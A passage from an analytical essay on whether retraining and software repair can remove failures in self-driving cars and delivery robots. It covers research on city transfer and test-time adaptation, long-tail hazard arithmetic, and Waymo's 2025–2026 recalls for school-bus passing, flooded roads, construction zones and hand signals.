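| Only ran out of time | 20.5 → 6.5 | 33.3 → 9.7 |

The NOMAD results are some of the best evidence that failures can be trained away. Practice on Boston's map helped much less in Singapore than practice on Singapore's own map, so the gain came largely from the right map and not just from more training. A policy that also had 3,200 recorded scenarios from Singapore did only modestly better than NOMAD. Much of what makes a new city difficult for these policies seems to be on its map, which engineers can have before the first car arrives.

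A collision in 0.7% of nine-second scenarios is still about one for every 21 minutes of simulated driving. In the main tests, the other moving cars ran the same policy, and the simulator did not require the policy to recognise things in camera images. Wang and colleagues say that maps omit some kerbside parking and access areas and that local driving habits are hard to learn from a map, and they do not claim that the policies are ready for real streets.

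Qian and colleagues' method, CityGen, takes labelled drives from Singapore and generates new camera images of the same scenes in the style of Boston, which it learns from unlabelled Boston video. The lanes and objects stay in the same positions, so the old labels remain valid. Training the detection model on these images and then on real Singapore ones raised its precision score in Boston from 10.18 to 13.06, which closed almost half of the gap to the model trained on both cities. The share of plans that led to a collision fell from 0.442% to 0.350%, slightly below the 0.373% of the planner trained on both cities.

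Training on the wrong data can make a planner worse. When Qian and colleagues generated synthetic images from descriptions of Singapore instead of Boston, the planner's average path error in Boston was 1.169 m, compared with 1.045 m for the planner trained without synthetic images.

### Adapting on the road

NOMAD and CityGen are both applied before the car sets off. Fang and colleagues propose a method that adapts a driving model during use, without labels. At each new camera frame, it measures how certain the model is about the objects it detects and how far the car's actual position is from the one the model predicted a frame earlier. It then adjusts a small fraction of the model's internal numbers to raise certainty and reduce the prediction error. In UniAD, it adjusts about 30,000 of 132 million numbers and takes about 47 milliseconds per frame.

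They tried adaptation on the model that was trained in Boston and whose planned paths led to many more collisions in Singapore. Adaptation removed 45.5% of the increase over Boston's collision rate in One-North, 44.4% in Queenstown and 8.0% in Holland Village. Holland Village had the highest collision rate of the three districts, and its rate fell only from 0.51% to 0.47%.

These results probably overstate how well the method works, because the tests used recorded drives. A human driver had determined the car's position at each moment, so the model was in effect getting small corrections from a person. A driverless car would compare its prediction with a position it had steered to itself. The error would be zero even if the car planned to drift out of its lane, as long as it did so accurately.

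Fang and colleagues ran closed-loop tests with noisy images, in which adaptation lowered the average share of routes with a collision from 66% to 56%. Most of the improvement came from one model, and when they had tried several settings, they reported the one with the best driving score.

Low confidence is one of the few signs that a system is somewhere unfamiliar, and training the model to be more certain removes that sign whether or not the model is right. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that confidence does not guarantee correctness, which is why they added the check on position.

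### What a repair can break

A network uses the same weights for many different situations, so training that corrects its response to one can worsen its response to another. Suppose every crossing in the second city has traffic lights, and the makers fine-tune the delivery robot only on recordings from that city. The robot may gradually lose its habit of looking for cars at crossings without lights, because no example in the new data reinforces it. Researchers call this forgetting. DAgger guards against it by retraining on all the old data together with the new, which takes more computing each time.

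Fine-tuning can also harm performance on inputs that neither the old nor the new data cover, as Kumar and colleagues showed in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022). They compared it with training only the network's last layer. Fine-tuning did better on images like the new training data, but could do worse on unfamiliar images when the shift was large. The worse results occur because fine-tuning changes the features the network extracts from images like the new data more than those it extracts from other images. The last layer adjusts to the changed features and fits the others badly. Training the last layer first and then the whole network gave better results on both kinds of image.

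This mechanism could make a robot fine-tuned for its second city perform better there but worse in a third. Something similar happened to the language models whose safeguards weakened after further training on harmless data.

Regression testing is the standard way to check that an update hasn't made a system worse. Before each release, engineers run the new version through a fixed collection of old situations, including every failure already repaired, and hold the release back if it does worse. Fang and colleagues' method includes a small version of this test. After each adjustment, it repeats the previous prediction with both the old and new numbers, and keeps the new ones only if they predict the car's position better. Under heavy image noise, the full method lowered the share of UniAD's plans that would have collided from 0.95% to 0.72%. Without the check, the share was 0.96%.

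The same experiments show how such a test can miss the harm that matters. In one variant, the researchers dropped the certainty signal and let the method adapt only to improve its predicted positions. Every adjustment it kept had passed the test, and the average path error fell from 1.38 m to 1.29 m, but the collision rate rose from 0.95% to 0.99%. That rise is small and may be due to chance, but the test measured position, not collisions, so it could not have prevented a larger one.

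A company's regression tests are far more extensive, but they too contain only situations that somebody has met or imagined. They are also too small to measure a failure that occurs once in 100 million miles. If a new version passes 30,000 randomly chosen test situations without a failure, the engineers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about one in 10,000 such situations.

Fixing a failure also weakens the earlier evidence that the system is safe. Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every software update may invalidate the experience gathered before it. A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every week drives only 4 million miles on each version, far short of the 275 million needed to show that it is no deadlier than human drivers. Successive versions behave mostly alike, so the older miles still provide some evidence, but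 nobody can say exactly how much.

### Ten common hazards or ten thousand rare ones

Suppose from here on that every repair works and breaks nothing else. How quickly a fleet becomes safer then depends on whether its failures come from a few common hazards or many rare ones. Say one fleet has ten hazards that each occur once per 100,000 miles, and another has 10,000 hazards that each occur once per 100 million miles. Both fleets start with one failure per 10,000 miles, and in both, engineers remove each hazard the first time it occurs.

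If a hazard occurs on average once every M miles, the chance that it has not yet occurred after m miles is e^(−m/M). Since only hazards that have not yet occurred are still dangerous, this is also the share of the original danger that remains.

| | Ten common hazards | 10,000 rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the first million miles | 10 | about 100 |
| Danger left after 1 million miles | 0.005% | 99% |
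| Danger left after 100 million miles | practically none | 37% |
| Danger left after 271 million miles | practically none | 7% |

After a million miles, the first fleet has almost nothing left to repair. The second fleet is only 1% safer, even though all of its hundred or so failures were repaired perfectly.

Koopman argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that if the long tail of real-world surprises is heavy enough, driving, failing and fixing alone may never produce a safe vehicle. The forum essay *What’s Hard About Long Tails?* argues more generally that iterative improvement cannot handle long tails. Its example is a self-driving car project that fixes the easy problems first and is left with all the others.

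The last row of the table supports the optimists, since Waymo's cars have already driven about that far without a human driver. At that distance, even the fleet with 10,000 rare hazards has lost 93% of its original danger, though only after more than 9,000 failures. But with a million hazards that each occur once per 10 billion miles, which also add up to one failure per 10,000 miles, 97% of the danger would remain. No fleet owner knows the true distribution, because it depends on hazards that have not happened yet.

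Early progress is a poor guide to whether new data can train failures away. If a fleet faced both the ten common hazards and the 10,000 rare ones, its failure rate would fall by almost half in the first few hundred thousand miles. The rate would then hardly move for tens of millions of miles, though the engineers might expect the next few hundred thousand to eliminate the remaining failures.

A driverless fleet can be safe enough without removing every hazard. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman says the relevant question is whether companies can catch enough hazards for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all. A reply to *What's Hard About Long Tails?* similarly describes a threshold of reliability that a product must reach before it has much economic value. The threshold is high for driverless cars because some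 risks are unacceptable and a low failure rate still means many failures in a large fleet.

### How much one repair covers

The arithmetic is too pessimistic because it assumes that each repair removes only one hazard. Training a robot to avoid one fallen branch should teach it something about other branches. Suppose the 10,000 rare hazards form 100 families of 100, and repairing any member of a family repairs them all. A hazard from each family then appears about once per million miles. After a million miles, 37% of the danger remains instead of 99%, and after five million, less than 1% remains. Much of the disagreement about long tails is therefore about how large these families are. Koopman himself recommended in 2018 that engineers generalise from what they see on the road to whole classes of unusual situations.

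Some families of related failures are clearly large, so one addition to the training data can fix many of them. Koopman's team once found that an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained neither rain nor construction zones. Adding examples of people in yellow would probably have helped it detect people in both raincoats and workers' vests. The CoinRun agent learned to go for coins anywhere after training with only a little variety in the coin's position.

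Other hazards come from combinations of ordinary things and are harder to group. Koopman compares two scenes that each contain a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop and drive on once the way is clear. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car has to wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Any decent training set contains all the parts of these scenes, but the correct response depends on how they are combined. A repair that teaches the car to wait for the worker could make it wait indefinitely for a pedestrian leaning on a signpost.

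Where the new situation lies in relation to the old ones also matters. Koopman gives the example of a system trained on dry and wet roads. A damp road lies between the two, and the system may treat it as either, so it may need more data for the cases in between. A frozen road lies outside the range of the training data, which may give the system no basis for a response, and adding recordings of damp roads will not help much.

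### When repair is enough

Retraining on new data is an adequate response to a failure only if somebody notices the failure, everyone involved survives it, the engineers find its real cause, and the new version reaches the fleet before the failure has recurred often.

Companies will notice nearly every crash, but they can easily overlook a case where a car misjudged a cyclist and the cyclist happened to swerve out of the way. Koopman wants them to treat a potentially severe event as a safety problem even if nobody was hurt, and to fix it the first time they see it. When hazards are rare, missing them can leave much of the danger in place. If engineers recognised only one in five occurrences in the fleet with 10,000 rare hazards, 58% of the original danger would remain after 271 million miles instead of 7%.

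Whether people can survive a failure depends mostly on the machine's weight and speed and on who is nearby. A pavement robot can bump into many people without killing anyone while its makers work on a fix, but a car that fails to detect pedestrians may kill someone the first time it fails.

New training data may not fix a failure if engineers misdiagnose its cause. An engineer who saw PlanT 2.0 fail at the construction site without traffic cones might conclude that it needed more practice at construction sites. But adding thousands of recordings, nearly all with cones, could strengthen the reliance on cones that caused the failure. Similarly, more examples of the expert's play did not help the Mario program when its character was already stuck.

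Developers may correctly diagnose a failure and still be unable to fix it. Koopman suspects that unwanted behaviour is especially hard to remove from end-to-end systems, in which one network does everything from processing camera images to planning the route. Working out which training data will change the behaviour can be hard, and he cites a school district's unsuccessful attempt to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

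Fast repair matters most for common hazards. In a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, a hazard that occurs once per 100,000 miles will occur about 240 more times if the repair takes six weeks. A hazard that occurs once per 100 million miles will probably not recur in that time, but in a fleet with 10,000 such hazards, repairing one removes only a ten-thousandth of the danger. That fleet, also driving 4 million miles a week, would at first have 400 failures a week, nearly every one of a new kind and needing its own diagnosis, repair and regression test.

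Retraining a system on data from one failure can prevent the next only if there is enough time between them. When the power failed in San Francisco, many self-driving cars met the same problem within minutes, and no fix could have reached even the last of them in time.

### Do small failures come before large ones?

The optimists' best answer to the problem of survival is that a fault will usually appear in a minor form first. A car that misjudges pedestrians will do so at walking pace as well as at full speed, and near misses are more common than deaths. Rohin Shah's optimism about AI in general depends on the same idea. Some who share this view expect the harm from AI to grow with its abilities, so that people would see many bad outcomes before the worst one. They admit that people may not act on what they see.

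Critics answer that better engineering makes failures of any given size less likely but sets no limit on how large the next one can be. Whether a car's mistake scratches a bumper or kills a child often depends on who is nearby. Suppose a fault causes nine minor failures for every fatal one, in random order. Its first failure then has a one in ten chance of being fatal. If the fleet has a hundred unrelated faults like this, about ten will kill somebody before any minor failure reveals them.

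Slow repair greatly increases this risk. If the fault causes five more failures while the engineers repair it, the chance that at least one of the six is fatal is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. If they repaired it before it recurred, the chance would stay at the first failure's 10%.

Engineers who have repaired many failures in one generation of AI still have to assume that the repairs will hold in a more capable generation with more opportunities to do harm. Moving to a more capable system is itself a change of conditions, and the dispute is about whether good results survive such changes. The problem is smaller for a delivery robot, whose weight and top speed stay the same between software versions, but it returns if the makers put the same policy into a heavier, faster delivery van.

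Minor incidents can also hide a fault by making it look like good behaviour. A Cruise car that pulled over after an ordinary side impact was doing what its engineers wanted. They could have seen this rule work in any number of such collisions without learning what the car would do with a person under it.

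## What happened when robotaxi faults were patched

In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to report a recall to the regulator, NHTSA, even if the remedy is only an over-the-air software update. Waymo filed at least five such reports between December 2025 and November 2026. Most give dates for the steps between the first known failure and the remedy, so readers can check how quickly Waymo repaired its fleet and whether the repairs kept working.

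### An update that sent cars past school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights with its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses but drove on too early. Waymo explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions, and it deployed the release widely in mid-September. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on to get out of the way.

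An update caused this fault, not a move to a new city. The streets, the buses and the rule about priority vehicles were the same as before, but the rule now received different predictions. This amounts to a distribution shift inside the software, since one component had to work with inputs unlike its earlier ones. Waymo presumably tested the release on many old situations first. The new predictions could have been more accurate on average and still had this effect on a car waiting for a bus.

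In the first failure Waymo knows of, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo's own monitoring detected it. In October, engineers studying a rise in such cases found the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to release the fix ahead of the normal schedule. It reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, with the last updated eight weeks after the first known failure. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

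Waymo's cars were driving about 2 million miles a week at the time, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Twelve citations in the seven weeks from 25 September to 14 November therefore amount to about one per 1.2 million miles. The failures were probably more frequent, since police can cite only what somebody has recorded. Waymo mentions "increased rates of events" but does not give the rates.

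Waymo's explanation does not fit every case. Atlanta's schools counted six cases between May and 11 November 2025, and any that happened before the August release must have had another cause. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email to Waymo from the head of NHTSA's defects office, mentions 19 more from Austin. The total of 25 is twice the number of citations Waymo linked to the fault. Some of the 25 may never have led to a citation, but others may have come from faults the November fix did not address.

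Waymo points out that a car passing a bus could still detect and avoid pedestrians. That second layer of protection may be why nobody was hurt, but it left little margin in at least one case. The Austin district said that a car drove on just after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Detecting children does not always prevent a collision. In January 2026, NHTSA opened a separate investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), after a car hit and slightly injured a child in Santa Monica.

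### Violations after the fix

In December 2025, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers at dealing with school buses. The Austin district kept reporting violations. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, writes that five happened after Waymo told the district on 5 November that its updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because the rollout continued until 17 November and some of the cars may not have been updated yet.

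The later incidents are harder to explain away. The district's total rose from 19 in late November to 24 by mid-January. The first 19 came in roughly the first three months of the school year, and the next five came in about eight weeks that included the winter holidays. The fix probably helped, but it did not stop the incidents.

Human drivers also pass school buses illegally. Cameras on all 519 of Austin's school buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo's 24 are a tiny share of that, but the rates can't be compared without knowing how far its cars drove in Austin. Before the school district worked with its current camera supplier, it saw 10,000 to 12,000 passes a year, and its transport director says that fewer drivers now reoffend. Updating a whole fleet at once should work better than correcting drivers one by one, but Waymo's cars kept passing buses illegally after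 they were updated.

In early December, the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Two or three more violations followed. The original fault depended on predictions about other road users, and the parked buses had no traffic around them, so the test may not have reproduced the conditions that triggered the fault.

At least one of the later violations happened differently. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students, at about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended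 stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. Nobody crashed. The account is preliminary, and the board has not yet determined a cause.

In the January case, the car stopped, waited and sent a sensible query to a remote worker, who gave the wrong answer. On a bus camera, this looks the same as a failure in which the car's software wrongly determines that the car is in the way, but fixing one does not fix the other. Preventing the January error would require better remote workers, better images for them, or a rule that the car stays stopped if its own sensors still suggest a stopped school bus.

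NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, on 6 November 2026. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the remedy was complete. The query is meant to establish whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

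The fix may have made a difference even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix was complete, and almost a year passed between then and the query. In an invented example, ten incidents a month before the fix and 2.5 a month afterwards would add up to 20 before and about 30 after, even though the monthly rate had fallen by three quarters.

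Waymo's reply makes the comparison less favourable. If the incidents stopped in March, the later ones all fell within about four months. For them to outnumber the earlier ones, the monthly rate in those months must have been at least about half the rate before the fix. This estimate is rough because the fleet was growing and an incident may not lead to a citation. Schools also close in the summer, so the record since March covers fewer school days than its length may suggest. Still, citations continued for some months after Waymo had called the remedy complete.

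The query covers 2,895 vehicles and the recall covers 3,067. The Straits Times does not explain the difference, which probably means little because NHTSA's totals are often estimates. When NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it put the fleet at 2,000. Less than two months later, Waymo reported 3,067.

### Deep water on a fast road

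On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) places the incident in San Antonio, during extreme weather. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down but still drove in. Nobody was hurt.

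The car recognised the danger, so the third premise of the argument for reassurance held, but the fourth failed because slowing down was the wrong response. Checking only whether the car detected the water would not have revealed the fault. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles with software going back to March 2022, so the fault may have existed for four years before a flood on a fast road exposed it.

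Waymo responded the same day by using weather-related controls and map changes to stop its cars operating at times and in places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This did not change how the cars drive. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter of 11 May, listed the final remedy as still under development and required an amended report.

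Some cars still drove into water after the interim remedy. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The flooded streets may have been slower ones, which the April restrictions did not cover, or the rain may have fallen where the weather controls did not predict it. Either way, Waymo had to widen the restriction from certain roads and hours to whole services.

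### Construction zones in Phoenix, then near San Francisco

The freeway recalls are more relevant to the question of new surroundings, because Waymo launched its freeway service only in 2025. A freeway has fewer kinds of road user than a city street, but cars travel much faster, and people work on foot in closed lanes.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, all in Phoenix. The cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into pre-planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put in place what it calls operational mitigations, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes closed for construction.

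The failure recurred in a second region after Waymo had acted on it in the first, though the cars entered the construction zones in a different way. In Phoenix they missed signs on a ramp. In the Bay Area they crossed from the next lane, either because they did not recognise the construction zone or because the software prioritised avoiding some other hazard. Better information about planned closures would help the cars recognise construction zones but would not correct the software's priorities. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until it had found the root causes.

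These events involved no reported collisions, but they could easily have been worse. Elliot Slade, who rode through a construction zone with his fiancée that month, told CBS News that the car sped up among the signs and lights and that he thought they were going to die.

The second repair was more extensive. In its amended report to NHTSA of 2 July, Waymo says the new software recognises freeway construction zones better, ranks them above other hazards and slows the car when it may be inside one. Waymo also improved its information about planned zones and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that has driven into one. It began updating the cars on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the updates by 29 June.

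On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the cars from state freeways on 11 November, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department noted that the new incidents came after Waymo's corrective actions. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that Waymo, which also stopped carrying passengers on freeways elsewhere, called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

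Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November for cars that enter closed freeway lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), an enthusiast site's account of the filing, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, a total of 11 in 40 days, compared with 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May. The fleet had grown, and Waymo does not publish its freeway mileage for either period, so the rate per mile may have fallen. But the June repair clearly did not solve the problem. Whether the fault is old or new matters less to road workers than to the engineers, who have to decide how broad the next repair should be.

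A second recall, filed the same day, followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. According to AutoSpies, the car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Passing traffic then hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The software had in effect dropped an instruction once the person who gave it was out of sight, much as Uber's software in Tempe dropped a pedestrian's track whenever it reclassified her. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed the update on 6 November, 26 weeks after the crash. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) confirms that both recalls cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles.

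### Code, data, maps and staying away

The table shows what Waymo changed in each case. The times run from the first known event until the remedy was in every car. For the June repair, they start from the Bay Area events of 18 May.

| Fault | Remedy | Time taken | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | New code | 8 weeks | More violations; no citations since March 2026, according to Waymo |
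| Entering deep water | Narrower operation and new maps (interim) | Same day | Service paused in Georgia and Texas in May |
| Construction zones, April | Narrower operation, then better information about closures | Not stated | Seven cars entered closed lanes in another region |
| Construction zones, June | New code, better information about closures, more remote help | 6 weeks | 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November |
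| Officers' hand signals | New code | 26 weeks | Too early to tell |
| Closed freeway lanes, November | Narrower operation (no freeway driving) | Final remedy pending | Too early to tell |

Waymo does not mention new training data in any of its reports. Because the filings describe any change as software, an update may well contain retrained networks, but an outsider cannot tell whether Waymo trained its cars to recognise construction zones on thousands of new recordings or wrote a rule about cones. These cases are therefore poor evidence for or against retraining in particular, though they are still good evidence about repair in general, because someone has to find the cause of a fault before fixing it by any method.

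Waymo traced one cause of the school bus violations to a specific release, component and faulty inference, and fixed it within weeks of finding it. The violations continued, at least partly because they had more than one cause. The April freeway repair seems to have been too narrow, since it addressed how the cars had entered closed lanes in Phoenix but not how they might enter them elsewhere. In the flood case, Waymo restricted the cars before it had any fix for how they drive.

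Restricting operation is the fastest remedy because it needs no full diagnosis, but it works only as far as the company can predict where the hazard will be. Weather forecasts give some notice of floods, and road authorities publish planned closures, but nobody can map in advance where a police car will slow traffic. Maps also go out of date, especially for construction. When prediction fails, the company has to restrict more. Waymo widened its restrictions from certain fast roads to whole services in two states, and from construction zones to every freeway.

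New code can cover situations nobody has predicted, but it takes weeks or months and can introduce faults of its own, as the August release did. A company that adds code for one hazard also has to rank that hazard against all the others. The cars that drove between the cones in May may have been avoiding something else on the freeway, and the June update deliberately changed the ranking. The new ranking could be wrong when the other hazard is more dangerous.

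Eight weeks is quick for the car industry, where owners usually have to bring a recalled car to a garage, but slow for a fleet that drives 2 million miles a week. Rather than wait, the Austin district demanded on 20 November 2025 that Waymo keep its cars off the streets from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it had made deeper changes. Waymo refused and said its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The halt would have removed more than eight hours of service a day, much of it at the busiest times. It would also have prevented the violation of 12 January, which happened at 7:55 in the morning and which the software fix could not have prevented.
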